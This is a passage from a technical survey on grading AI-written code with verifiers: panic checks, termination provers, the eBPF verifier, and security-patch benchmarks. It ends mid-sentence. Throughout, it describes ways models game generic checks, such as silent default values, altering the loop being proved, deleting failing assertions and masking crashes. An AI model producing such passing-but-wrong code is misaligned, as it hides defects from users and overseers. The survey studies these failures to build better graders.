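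Kani can also remove the limit on length if the user supplies a loop invariant. It checks that the invariant holds at the start, then gives the variables the loop may change arbitrary values that satisfy the invariant. It runs the loop body once from there and checks that the invariant still holds. Delmas and colleagues applied this to the greatest-common-divisor function that plain bounded checking had failed to verify in an hour. Kani verified it for all positive 64-bit inputs in 0.54 seconds.

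However, the solver could not handle the natural postcondition, that the result divides both inputs. The researchers had to require only that the result is positive, a condition that a function that always returns 1 also satisfies.

A check for panics would have flagged Cloudflare's `unwrap()` if the harness allowed the file to be too large. But an engineer who knew that the system used about 60 features might reasonably have assumed a maximum of 200. The check would then have passed, and the assumption would have failed months later when a database changed in another part of the company.

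### A compiler and a timekeeping library

In *A Tale of Two Case Studies*, Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) used SeaBMC to look for panics in Winch, a compiler written in Rust. The Stellar blockchain plans to use Winch to compile programs that its users upload. Hundreds of machines run the same programs and must get the same results, so an upload that made Winch panic could stop many of them at once.

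Whole compilations were too complex for the tool. The team removed the parser, replaced other components with simple stand-ins, and wrote 14 harnesses for the remaining 3,300 lines. This took three person-months, mostly because Winch depends on many undocumented conditions. For example, a comparison operation requires its second operand to be in a particular register. A harness that breaks such a condition produces a panic that the full compiler may never reach.

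SeaBMC generated a small program that reproduced one of the panics, and by stepping through it in a debugger, the researchers discovered that Winch requires a machine with 64-bit pointers. They documented this requirement, set the pointer size to 64 bits in the harness, and continued. The final result covers only selected parts of a modified snapshot of Winch, so it does not show that the whole compiler is free of panics. The harnesses also checked some functional properties, such as what an operation leaves on the stack, but they did not check that Winch translates programs correctly, which Stellar needs as much as panic-freedom.

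The team also wrote 83 harnesses for four Rust data-structure libraries and ran them with both SeaBMC and Kani. SeaBMC was usually at least ten times faster and timed out on one harness, compared with five for Kani. The times exclude SeaBMC's preprocessing, which simplifies the code considerably before the solver starts, so the difference in total running time may be smaller.

Hifitime, the timekeeping library from the first section, shows what panic checks leave behind. When Delmas and colleagues added contracts that describe correct results, they found these six bugs:

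| Bug | Could a panic check find it? |
|---|---|
| `total_nanoseconds()` subtracts instead of adding for long negative durations | No |
| Multiplying a time unit by the smallest 64-bit integer panics | Yes |
| A number becomes infinite while the program multiplies a duration by a fraction | No |
| Two points in time on opposite sides of the reference date can count as equal, although one sorts before the other | No |
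| Two durations of opposite sign can count as equal, although one is less than the other | No |
| The calendar check overflows in the year 2,147,483,647 | Yes |

The earlier panic checks could not express four of the six bugs, although the paper says this of all six. The researchers found the duration-comparison error by hand while tracing the cause of the similar error in comparing points in time.

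The comparison errors break the Rust standard library's rule that equality and ordering must agree. A program that sorts a list of times and removes duplicates could delete a non-duplicate entry without crashing.

Contracts also helped the panic checks finish. Of 158 automatically generated harnesses, 57 had exceeded their 60-second limit because each re-analysed the same internal loop. Once Kani had verified a contract for the function containing that loop, it could use the contract in place of the function's code.

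An AI coding assistant drafted the contracts, and a researcher chose the functions and reviewed the drafts. Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody has to trust such contracts because Kani checks each one against the code, but that check doesn't show that the contract itself is right. Kani would also have confirmed a contract that called for the mistaken subtraction. The three drafts that failed caused time-outs or a compilation error, so they provide no evidence that Kani catches a contract that misstates what the function should do. The subtraction error was found because the function's contract was based on the documented format of a duration, not on what the code did.

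### The case for requiring panic-freedom

A panic that outsiders can trigger can be as damaging as an attack. Kani found a panic of this kind in Cedar, a language for access-control rules. One function searched text for repeated occurrences of a string. If the string was a multi-byte character, the function could try to cut the text in the middle of a character and panic. Cedar's developers were already testing the code against a formal model but had missed this panic.

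Such panics can be very hard to find by testing. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, a fuzzer ran more than 16 million inputs without triggering an assertion failure that Kani found in 20 seconds. The assertion failed only near the size at which a number needs a second byte.

Embedded systems and operating-system kernels may also have no way to recover from a panic. A web server can restart after one, but a flight controller may not have time to, and a kernel panic stops every program on the machine.

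Developers of safety-critical software have treated the absence of run-time errors as a standard goal for decades. Many use SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with its own verifier. Ada raises an exception in many situations where Rust would panic. AdaCore and Thales' *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* (2018) defines five levels of assurance:

| Level | What the developer establishes |
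|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset |
| Bronze | The program initialises data before reading it and accesses global data only as intended |
| Silver | No run-time errors occur |
| Gold | Selected safety or security properties also hold |
| Platinum | The program meets its full functional specification |

The guidance recommends Silver as the default for critical software and Gold only for the parts that need it. Silver is achievable for large codebases. The developers of iFACTS, a system for British air traffic controllers, applied it to more than 200,000 lines of code.

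To reach Silver, SPARK developers normally move checks to places where the program can handle a bad value sensibly, rather than hiding errors. Suppose a procedure stores a number in a variable that can't be negative. The developer adds the precondition that the number is at least zero, and the verifier checks this at every call. A caller that can't guarantee this needs a precondition of its own, and so on up to code that has tested the number.

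Once a proof is complete, developers can also compile the program without run-time checks, which makes it faster. This is reasonable only if the proof's assumptions are correct, because without the checks an out-of-range index would cause an invalid memory access instead of an exception.

AdaCore and Thales warn against "pleasing the tools", meaning changing a program only to reduce the number of messages. They advise developers to write a justification for a false alarm instead. A model rewarded for each message it removes has an incentive to change the program even when the alarm is false.

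### The case for letting a program stop

A failed check means the program is in a state its author did not expect. If the program continues, it may save corrupted data or pass wrong results to other programs, and by the time someone notices, the cause may be hard to find. A panic limits the damage and records where the check failed.

Brooker (2025) argues in *What Now?*, a response to the Cloudflare outage, that whether a program should crash on an error depends on the rest of the system. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, first considers whether many machines are likely to fail together. If one machine fails independently of the others, crashing is the cleanest response because the others can take over while it restarts, and nobody has to design and test a degraded mode. If the same input can crash every machine, the system should reject the input and continue.

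The program must also be able to continue meaningfully. A program with a bad configuration file can often use the previous one. But some databases keep several copies of their data and update them by sending each copy instructions such as "add 1 to `x`". A copy that skips an instruction it can't read will have the wrong value of `x` from then on, and later instructions may spread the error, so it is better for that copy to stop.

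By these criteria, Cloudflare's proxy should not have panicked, because every machine received the same file and an earlier, valid version existed. Stellar has a harder problem, because an upload that crashes one machine may crash them all, but a machine that skips it will reach a different result from the others. When neither stopping nor continuing is acceptable, it makes sense to spend months proving that the situation cannot arise.

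A grader given only a single function has none of this context, and the same `unwrap()` could be a serious fault in a proxy but good practice in a database.

### A function that cannot panic and gives wrong answers

This function takes money from an account and returns the new balance in cents:

```rust
fn withdraw(balances: &mut [u64], account: usize, amount: &str) -> u64 {
    let cents: u64 = amount.parse().unwrap();
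    balances[account] -= cents;
    balances[account]
}
```

Either of its first two lines can panic. A model that has to remove the panics might write this instead:

```rust
fn withdraw(balances: &mut [u64], account: usize, amount: &str) -> u64 {
    let cents: u64 = amount.parse().unwrap_or(0);
    match balances.get_mut(account) {
        Some(b) => { *b = b.saturating_sub(cents); *b }
        None => 0,
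    }
}
```

An amount the function cannot read becomes 0, a missing account has a balance of 0, and `saturating_sub` returns 0 where ordinary subtraction would go below it. Starting from a balance of 5,000 cents, the two versions return:

| Request | Original, debug build | Original, release build | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"2000"` | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| `"8000"` | panic | 18,446,744,073,709,548,616 | 0 |
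| `"80.00"` | panic | panic | 5,000 |
| `"2000"` from an account that does not exist | panic | panic | 0 |

If a cash machine pays out whenever the function returns, the rewritten version pays out 8,000 cents but deducts only 5,000. For the request `"80.00"`, it deducts nothing. Kani would pass the rewritten version and fail the original, although the original is safer in a debug build. In the release build, the original has the worst result in the table, so overflow is worth checking for even when the deployed program would not panic.

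A better version is also free of panics:

```rust
enum Refusal { BadAmount, NoAccount, TooLittleMoney }

fn withdraw(balances: &mut [u64], account: usize, amount: &str)
    -> Result<u64, Refusal>
{
    let cents: u64 = amount.parse().map_err(|_| Refusal::BadAmount)?;
    let b = balances.get_mut(account).ok_or(Refusal::NoAccount)?;
    *b = b.checked_sub(cents).ok_or(Refusal::TooLittleMoney)?;
    Ok(*b)
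}
```

On an error, each `?` ends the function early and returns the error to the caller. A panic check gives this version and the faulty one the same grade. The faulty one takes less code to use because callers don't have to handle errors, so a model under pressure to pass may well prefer it. AI systems already write code like the faulty version. For example, the rounding function in Claude's C Compiler returns its input unchanged on overflow. A security patch can suppress a crash in the same way.

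Cloudflare's response to the outage went further than removing panics. Its *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the proxy should have fallen back on validated default settings, so that traffic could pass with less precise bot detection. Cloudflare reports that by spring 2026 its systems kept the last valid configuration where possible, and that for the remaining cases its engineers had decided individually whether to let traffic through or block it.

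The company also adopted a rule against `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers flag violations for a person to examine. Cloudflare says such rules would have stopped the faulty code before release. But the rule covers only one row of the table of panics above. A programmer could also comply by writing `.unwrap_or_default()`, which might have given the proxy an empty list of features and meaningless scores. Deciding what to do instead of panicking matters more than the ban, and it requires knowing what the scores are for.

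### Panics as part of the specification

A compromise is to allow a panic under stated conditions and prove that the function panics exactly when those conditions hold. Rust libraries already tend to document such conditions. The documentation for `largest` could say that the function panics if the list is empty.

This takes two proofs. The Kani harness that assumes a non-empty list shows that the function never panics on lists of one to four elements. To show that it does panic on an empty list, one can place an error marker after the call:

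```rust
let v: [i32; 0] = [];
largest(&v);               // should panic here
verifier::error!();        // reached only if it did not
```

SeaBMC supports this with a setting in which a panic ends the execution without counting as an error. The proof succeeds if no execution reaches the marker. Tafese and colleagues used this technique to prove that `push`, a TinyVec function that adds an element to a list of fixed capacity, panics when the list is full. Kani's option for expected panics is weaker because it requires only that at least one execution panics.

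SeaBMC's setting also made checks 2.4 times faster on average over 24 harnesses, though part of that speedup comes from one harness that timed out without it. Using the setting alone as a grader would be a mistake, because a function that panics on every input would pass, since it never reaches an error marker or violates an assertion.

The stated conditions also need checking, because a model could document that its function "panics if the input is invalid" and then treat inputs that are hard to handle as invalid. The grader can check each condition against the function's callers, as it would an assumption in a harness. For data from outside the program, somebody has to decide which inputs to accept and what the program should do with the rest.

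Once that decision exists, a grader can catch many silent defaults without reference answers. It runs the program on inputs that have no right answer, such as a withdrawal from a missing account. The program passes if it returns an error value, or if it panics as documented and the system can tolerate a panic, but fails if it returns an ordinary-looking balance.

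## Termination provers and language models on the competition's termination tasks

A test can catch a panic or an invalid memory access when it happens. *CWM* (2025), which introduces a language model for code, points out that running a program for a finite time can't show that it never terminates, and that nobody can run every input to show that it always does. Termination provers therefore analyse a program's loops instead of just running them.

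### Why no tool can decide every program

Suppose someone wrote a function `terminates` that took the text of any program and always gave the right answer. This program would defeat it:

```c
void contrary(void) {
    if (terminates(MY_OWN_TEXT)) while (1) { }
}
```

Suppose a function `terminates` could decide whether any program finishes. A program could call it on itself, then run forever if the answer is yes and finish at once if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong, so `terminates` cannot exist. This is Turing's halting problem. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) notes that Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including memory safety.

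The proof assumes unlimited memory. A program with fixed memory and no further input must eventually finish or repeat an earlier state, so in principle a tool could run it until one of these happens. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is rarely practical.

Provers still settle many programs because most loops do something simple, such as counting up to a limit or working through a list. A prover searches for a proof that the loop must end or that it can run forever, and returns "unknown" if it finds neither.

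### Ranking functions and recurrent sets

This loop keeps subtracting `y` from `x`:

```c
while (x > 0) x = x - y;
```

The shrinking quantity that proves termination, as in the first section, is called a ranking function. Its values must come from a set in which they can't keep decreasing forever, such as the whole numbers from zero up. If `y` is at least 1, `x` is a ranking function, because it is positive whenever a pass begins and each pass reduces it by at least 1. The number of passes is therefore at most the starting value of `x`.

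If `y` is 0, `x` never changes. The states with `x` positive and `y` equal to 0 form a recurrent set, a set of states that the loop never leaves. To confirm this, a prover checks that every state in the set satisfies the loop condition and that one pass leads back into the set. It must also check that the program can reach the set. If `y` can be any number, the program can reach the set, so it does not always terminate.

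When `y` is negative, whether the loop ends depends on the arithmetic. With unlimited integers, `x` grows forever, but with 32-bit integers that wrap around, `x` eventually becomes negative and the loop ends. In C, the overflow is undefined behaviour, so the language standard does not determine whether the loop ends.

Some loops need a more elaborate argument. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this one:

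```c
while (x > 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }
```

When the loop starts with `x = 3` and `y = -2`, `x` takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0. Because `x` rises before it falls, it is not a ranking function, and the paper proves that no linear formula in `x` and `y` is a ranking function either. A two-phase ranking function works, because `-y` falls until it is negative, and from then on `x` falls on every pass.

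Traditional provers search for ranking functions by fixing a template, such as *ax* + *by* + *c*, and using a solver to find suitable values of *a*, *b* and *c*. If the template is too simple, the search fails even though the loop terminates, so a failed search is not evidence that the program runs forever.

### Three provers

UAutomizer, AProVE and PROTON took the top three places for termination in both 2025 and 2026, and they work differently.

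- UAutomizer represents the program as an automaton, a graph of its possible paths. It picks a path that goes round a loop, looks for a ranking function for it, and removes all other paths that the same argument covers. If no looping paths remain, the program terminates.
- AProVE translates the program into a simpler system of rules about integers. One of its components, KoAT, infers limits on how many steps these rules can take.
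- PROTON uses CBMC to look for a loop state that recurs, which would prove that the program can run forever. If it finds none, it falls back on what Sultan and colleagues describe as "high-confidence termination checks", which suggests that some of its "terminates" answers are not full proofs.

The points they earned on different kinds of program in 2026, from SV-COMP, show how much the choice of tool matters:

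| Programs | Maximum | PROTON | AProVE | UAutomizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex control flow | 501 | 441 | 400 | 393 |
| Heap data, such as linked lists | 390 | 352 | 286 | 168 |
| Linux device drivers | 257 | 37 | not entered | 201 |
| uthash, a hash-table library | 64 | 54 | not entered | 0 |

A grader that used only UAutomizer would leave every uthash program undecided, and one that used only PROTON would do badly on drivers. Running both would help with these gaps but would take more computing time.

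### Language models on 2,328 tasks

Sultan and colleagues, from Meta, Bloomberg and three universities, tested language models on the competition's 2025 termination tasks, a set of 2,328 C programs of which about two thirds terminate. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". For non-termination they also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could follow forever. UAutomizer checked these witnesses.

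The researchers collected 20 answers per program and scored them in two ways. One method picked a single answer at random. The other picked ten and accepted a verdict only if all the definite answers among them agreed, treating any disagreement as "unknown". The scores use the competition's points, which penalise wrong answers heavily:

| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten votes | Programs without agreement | Correct non-termination answers with an accepted witness |
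|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

The maximum score was 4,079. In the official competition, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with voting would have come second and third. The comparison is approximate because the models ran on different hardware without the competition's limits. The study also used only one validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the models might have scored somewhat higher in the competition.

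Voting helped the weaker models most because it turned many of their wrong answers into "unknown", which loses no points. Voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time.

GPT-5's published accuracy figures imply that only 2–3% of its single answers were wrong or missing. How many verdicts a grader can check also matters. GPT-5 produced an accepted witness for 40.7% of all the non-terminating programs. In the 2026 competition, PROTON got credit for 512 of 800 (64%), although the tasks were not identical. Most of GPT-5's rejected witnesses had the right format but did not describe a valid infinite execution.

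The "terminates" verdicts are a bigger problem for a grader because the models gave no evidence for them, and the scoring rules did not require any. Much of the models' total score therefore comes from answers that nobody could have checked without already knowing the result.

Accuracy also fell as programs got longer. Programs that GPT-5 wrongly classified as terminating averaged about 13,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with about 4,400 for those it correctly classified as terminating. GPT-5's failure rate was close to zero for simple loops, arrays and recursion, but 15% for a group of programs based on multi-threaded code.

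The researchers also tried a simpler kind of evidence. They asked for a formula that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. One of the programs contains this loop:

```c
while (y > 0) {
    if (x < 0) y = ~x;      // equals -x - 1
    else y = y - 1;
}
```

If `x` is −2 or less, every pass sets `y` to the same positive number, so the right formula is `x < -1 and y > 0`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an equivalent formula 87% of the time on 40 short programs and 77% of the time on 40 programs with products or squares in their conditions. Such a formula can be more useful than a verdict because it lets a developer decide whether the program ever has to handle those inputs.

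### Newer models, and a way to check them

Newer models have since replaced those in the earlier study. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 500 competition tasks, including 50 terminating and 50 non-terminating programs. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.5% of the terminating programs and 89% of the non-terminating ones. Its accuracy fell to 70% on non-terminating programs of 101–400 lines, though that group contains only about ten programs. The models answered without extended reasoning, so these results do not show that Opus 4.7 is worse than the models in the earlier study.

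Other models in the test were heavily biased towards one answer. Mistral Large 3 recognised every terminating program but only 47.5% of the non-terminating ones. One that it got wrong contains this loop, where `x` is an unsigned integer:

```c
while (x != 0) x = x - 2;
```

The loop ends if `x` starts even. If `x` starts odd, it goes from 1 to the largest unsigned number, which is also odd, so it never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3 identified the wraparound but still predicted that `x` would reach 0. Across all the models, about half of the missed non-terminating programs involved confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate".

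A more reliable method is to have a model suggest the ranking function and a prover check it, as Li and colleagues do in a system called RAINFALL. The model adds code that records the ranking function's value before and after each loop iteration, and assertions that the value falls and stays within its limits. UAutomizer then tries to prove the assertions. If it fails, the model gets the error report and tries again, up to five times.

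The system also checks that the model has not changed the program. Given the loop with `x = x - y` and `y = y + 1`, the model might replace the first assignment with `x = x - 1`. The ranking function `x` would then be correct only for the altered program. In tests on 170 programs, the checks caught three changes of this kind, 16 incomplete sets of assertions and five false assertions.

| Tool | Termination proved, out of 358 terminating programs |
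|---|---|
| RAINFALL with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 333 |
| LOOPY, an earlier system based on a language model | 314 |
| PROTON | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |
| RAINFALL and PROTON together | 346 |

On the 170 programs the researchers used to compare models, RAINFALL proved 163 with GPT-5.5 at an average cost of nine cents per program, 161 with DeepSeek at 1.5 cents, and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7 at 29 cents. The choice among these three models made little difference to the number of proofs, and none of the models had to be trusted.

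The programs each contain a single loop, and most come from public collections the models may have seen in training. The paper's definition of termination also ignores overflow, which it leaves to a separate check. That is risky for a loop such as this:

```c
for (unsigned char i = 0; i <= 255; i++) { }
```

With unlimited integers, the loop ends after 256 passes, and 255 − `i` is a ranking function. In C, an `unsigned char` usually holds only 0 to 255, so `i` returns to 0 and the loop never ends. This wrapping is legal, so a check for undefined behaviour would not report it. A grader therefore needs a prover that models the language's actual arithmetic.

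### Termination as a grade for ordinary code

Some correct programs, such as web servers and operating systems, should keep running until somebody stops them. Of the 215 Linux driver tasks in the 2026 competition, 173 count as non-terminating, probably in many cases because the surrounding test code can keep calling the driver indefinitely. A better requirement for such software is that it finishes handling each request. But someone then has to identify the loop that is supposed to run forever, which is a small piece of functional specification.

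A program can also terminate only on paper:

```c
uint64_t i = 0;
do { work(); i++; } while (i != 0);
```

If `work()` always returns, the loop ends after 2⁶⁴ passes, when `i` wraps back to 0. At a billion passes a second, that takes 584 years. Most users need a limit on running time, which is a stronger property than termination. Tools like KoAT can sometimes infer a limit on the number of steps, but somebody has to decide how many are acceptable.

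Ordinary code also contains much that provers find difficult. A loop that reads a file until the end terminates only if the file has an end, and a library call that waits for a network reply may never return. The prover needs a stand-in for each such call, and the verdict depends on what the stand-in assumes. Linked data structures cause another problem:

```c
while (p != NULL) p = p->next;
```

A loop that walks a linked list terminates if the list ends, but runs forever if the last element points back to an earlier one. The natural ranking function is the number of elements left, which no variable in the program stores. The prover must infer the shape of the list from the code that built it.

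Searching only for definite non-termination is easier to scale up. In *Non-Termination Proving*, Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025) ran a tool called Pulse<sup>∞</sup> on more than 100 million lines of open-source and company code and found over 30 previously unknown problems. The tool analyses functions separately and reports a problem only when it has an argument that the code can run forever. This suits a developer looking for bugs, but the absence of a report doesn't prove that a program terminates. At about one finding per three million lines, the tool would find nothing in nearly all short generated programs, so it would hardly help to compare models.

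Most graders instead use a time limit, and fail a program that has not finished a test after, for example, ten seconds. This takes little effort, works in any language, and catches the 584-year loop that a prover would pass. But the grader can't tell from a timeout whether the program was stuck or just slow, and the result can change with the load on the machine. A program can also finish every test and still run forever on another input, as the loop that subtracts 2 would if the tests used only small even numbers. A time limit is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a program is usable on typical inputs, but a prover is more useful when an attacker might choose the input.

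Both methods can reward a bad repair. In the first section, `largest_loop` got stuck when an element equalled the largest so far. A model could fix the hang by making the loop stop after 1,000 passes and return the largest value found. For `[3, 3, 5]`, the function would then return 3 instead of 5. It would pass every generic check, and people would be more likely to miss the wrong answer than the original hang.

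### Languages that require a termination argument

Some languages avoid the undecidability problem by making the programmer responsible for the argument. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requires one for every loop and recursive function by default:

```dafny
method Drain(start: int, y: int)
  requires y >= 1
{
  var x := start;
  while x > 0
    decreases x
  {
    x := x - y;
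  }
}
```

The `decreases` line gives the ranking function, and the verifier checks it. Dafny can guess simple ones, including this one, so programmers often leave the line out. Without the requirement that `y` is at least 1, the check would fail.

Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, has a further reason to insist on termination. In Lean, a proof is a kind of program, and the type `False` stands for a statement with no proof. Consider this definition:

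```lean
def nonsense (n : Nat) : False := nonsense n
```

The function is declared to return a proof of `False`, but it only calls itself. If Lean accepted it as an ordinary definition, anyone could use it to prove anything. Lean rejects it because the argument `n` never gets smaller.

Both languages let programmers opt out of the termination check, with `decreases *` in Dafny and `partial` in Lean. A grader should count code that uses these as unproved unless the task calls for endless execution, as in a server's main loop. Programmers can also pass the check by adding a counter that falls by one at each step and returning a default value when it runs out. This has the same weakness as the limit of 1,000 passes.

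This approach is attractive for AI-written code mainly because it simplifies scoring. The model must supply an argument the tool can check, so the grader can treat "unknown" as a failure and let the model try again. However, a model may avoid a good algorithm because its termination is hard to prove.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux already uses a gate of this kind. eBPF lets users load small programs into the operating-system kernel to filter network packets, enforce security rules or collect performance data. An error there could crash or compromise the whole machine, so the kernel checks each program before running it. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the eBPF verifier checks that a program is memory safe, has bounded control flow and terminates on all inputs. It does not check whether the program does its intended job, so a packet filter that discards every packet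 can pass.

The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks a range of possible values for each register. If it cannot establish that an operation is safe, it rejects the program. It therefore treats unknowns as failures, and safe programs sometimes fail. Cai and colleagues give an example that stores two records in an 800-byte buffer:

```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...);
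if (usize < 0) return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The first call writes `usize` bytes, and the second can use only the remaining space, so neither can write past the end. But the verifier tracks the starting position and the length separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so its analysis allows the second write to reach byte 1,600. Eva failed to preserve the relation between `start` and `len` in the same way.

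Other rejections have even less to do with the program's quality. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe test programs that the standard verifier rejects because of errors on branches that can never run. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) includes a correct program that is rejected because of how the compiler translated it with optimisation turned off. Developers cannot always look up the rules, because nobody has formalised or explicitly documented what counts as a safe eBPF program, according to *BeePL* (2025).

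One proposed remedy lets the user supply a proof when the verifier cannot find one, so the kernel only has to check it. Researchers have used this method to get thousands of previously rejected safe programs accepted. But Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing proof checker, some of which would let an attacker forge a proof for an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. They also proved that it finishes in time proportional to the size of its input, a limit that termination alone does not guarantee.

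*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) reports nine bugs that the gate missed in real eBPF programs. The developers have since fixed eight of them. Two programs cut off command names because they passed the size of a pointer instead of the size of the array. Another, BMC, used the code 2 to let a packet through. That is correct for one type of network program, but BMC's code ran as another type, where 2 means "discard". Some of the bugs affect security. One program copied about 4,000 bytes of neighbouring kernel memory along with each file name, which exposed addresses that help attackers.

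Dasu and colleagues argue that a grader can catch many such bugs without knowing a program's purpose. Every eBPF program should initialise the data it publishes, check whether its calls to the kernel succeeded, and use the action codes for its program type. These rules are more specific than memory safety but still apply to a whole class of programs, as do the power-management rules that BMC-Agent used for Linux drivers.

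Their system also uses each existing program as a reference. A language model translates the program from C to Rust, and a solver checks whether the two versions can behave differently. It proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent, excluding runs that trigger certain safety errors in the original. This comes much closer to a functional grade than the kernel's own check does, and it needs no written specification. A difference may mean the translation is wrong or has corrected a bug in the original, so the system has to investigate each one. The method also requires a program that already does the job, and there usually isn't one when someone asks a model to write new code.

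## Security patches graded by whether the crash disappears

Security repair is one of the few settings where a reference program normally exists. When the developers of an open-source project fix a vulnerability, they publish the corrected version, and researchers can compare it with an AI-written patch for the same vulnerability. These comparisons give the best available measurements of how often code that no longer crashes is still wrong.

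### The usual grade

A repair task starts with a vulnerable program and a crash input, an input known to trigger the vulnerability. Security researchers call this input a proof of concept. A patch passes if the program still builds and the crash input no longer causes a crash or a sanitizer report. Some graders also run the project's existing tests.

Meta illustrated the task with this function when it released a benchmark called AutoPatchBench in April 2025:

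```c
void process_input(const char *input) {
    char buffer[8];
    strcpy(buffer, input);                 // no length check
    printf("Processed: %s\n", buffer);
}
```

An input of eight or more characters overflows the buffer. Meta's example fix copies at most seven characters and adds the zero byte that ends a C string. The crash disappears, but for the input `Elizabeth` the program now prints `Processed: Elizabe`. That may be acceptable, or the function may need a larger buffer or an error message. The crash input comes without an expected result, so it can't be used to check which behavior is correct.

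A patch can also pass by hiding the failure. Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest in automated vulnerability repair, gives the example of wrapping a Java program's entry point in a block that catches every exception.

### AutoPatchBench

Meta tried a simple repair program with several language models on 113 C and C++ vulnerabilities, each with its cause in a single function. The program showed the model the crash report and the functions named in it. If the patch did not compile or the crash remained, the model could try again. All the models produced a passing patch for about 60% of the tasks.

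Meta then applied two further checks, ten minutes of fuzzing and differential testing. The differential testing ran the patched program and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs and compared the values of their variables. Only 5–11% of the tasks had a patch that passed both checks.

Security experts also reviewed 44 patches by one model, Llama 4 Maverick, that had survived the fuzzing. They accepted five.

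| | Experts accepted | Experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed differential testing | 5 | 7 |
| Failed differential testing | 0 | 32 |

Differential testing rejected none of the five good patches, but five are too few to show that it rarely rejects good ones. It also passed more bad patches than good ones, so even the 5–11% figure is probably too high.

These results are an early baseline. The models are now out of date, and the repair program could change only one of the functions in the crash report. Meta found that models were more likely to hide the crash without fixing its cause when they had to try again within the same attempt. This may still apply to newer systems that let a model retry.

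### PVBench and PHP's `range` function

PHP's `range` function returns a list of evenly spaced values between two arguments. According to PHP's documentation, if one argument is a number and the other a string such as `'0'`, the function converts the string and returns numbers. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe a vulnerability in how it recognised such mixtures. PHP has a numeric code for each type, with 6 for a string, and the function added the two codes together. In outline:

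```c
if (start_type >= 6 || end_type >= 6) {
    if (start_type + end_type < 12) goto numbers;   // not two strings
    low  = first_character(start);
    high = first_character(end);
    /* ... build a list of characters ... */
}
```

The call `range(9.9, '0')` produced the codes 5 and 7, which add up to 12, the same sum as the codes for two strings. PHP therefore treated the number 9.9 as a string and crashed.

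PHP's developers replaced the sum with a separate comparison for each argument, which sends the call to the numeric branch. An AI-written patch kept the sum and, just before the two reads, added a check that throws an error if either argument is not a string.

| Version | Result of `range(9.9, '0')` |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | crash |
| AI-written patch | error: the first argument must be a valid string |
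| Developers' patch | ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 |

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the documentation promises a result for this call, not an error.

The developers had also added a test that makes this call and expects the ten numbers. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, PVBench, from 209 vulnerabilities with such tests in 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair systems, each separately with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and made five attempts per vulnerability. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of system and model.

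The researchers then compared the 1,250 patches with the developers' own. Of these, 680 changed the right part of the code but broke required behaviour, as in the `range` example. Another 515 changed a different function from the one the developers fixed, often the function where the crash appeared. The remaining 55 had technical faults, such as an overflow check that relied on undefined behaviour, so a compiler could remove it.

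Of the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests, the researchers found 172 that bypassed a safety check. Some deleted the assertion that had failed, or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would hold. Counting these, 1,422 of the 2,952 patches (48%) were wrong. A grader that checks only for aborts would reward deleting an assertion, because the program no longer stops there.

However, some of the new tests compare a program's complete output, including the wording of its error messages. A patch that rejects a malformed file with a differently worded error would fail such a test, so a few of the 1,250 patches may be sound.

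### Expert review of the AIxCC patches

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews the final, which had 63 planted vulnerabilities in C and Java projects. For comparison, it also tests two baseline systems on the same vulnerabilities: the coding agent Claude Code, with a model from early 2025, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes patches.

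The automatic validation built each patched program, replayed the crash input and ran functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

| System | Passed automatic validation | Judged wrong by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |

The two highest-scoring competitors did much better, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. They typically tested a patch on several crash inputs or had a language model review it. They could also choose which patches to submit, so the comparison with the baselines is not exact. Many of the review's authors belonged to Team Atlanta, whose winning system includes MultiRetrieval, but that agent did not do well in the baseline results.

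Some of the wrong patches show how a repair can satisfy one generic property and leave the program worse:

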